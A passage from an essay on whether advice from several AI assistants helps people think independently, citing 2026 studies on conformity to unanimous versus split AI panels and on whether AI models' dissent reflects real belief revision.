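A newcomer could try to escape the loop by consulting several assistants. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an experiment in which 348 people made predictions about strangers, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and could revise them after advice from one, three or five AIs. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. When people in the reoffending task disagreed with most of a five-AI panel, they switched to the majority's answer 67% of the time if the panel was unanimous, 38% if one AI dissented, and 21% if the panel split three to two.

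One dissenting assistant might therefore have made a newcomer much less ready to accept the consensus dismissal. But people in that task who initially disagreed with the panel ended up right 67% of the time when it was unanimous and 37% of the time when it had one dissenter, because unanimous panels were usually right. Dissent made people more independent without making them more accurate. Nobody could look up the answer to a question like superintelligence, so the newcomer could not have known whether independence had helped.

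Dissent can also be superficial. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) tested temporary disagreement in groups of AI models. With GPT-4o-mini, the results were consistent with disagreement helping. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it helped only when the models revised their beliefs as well as the wording of their answers. An assistant that ended every reply with "some experts disagree" would have added very little. Even five assistants might all have quoted the same panel if they were trained on the text of 2010.
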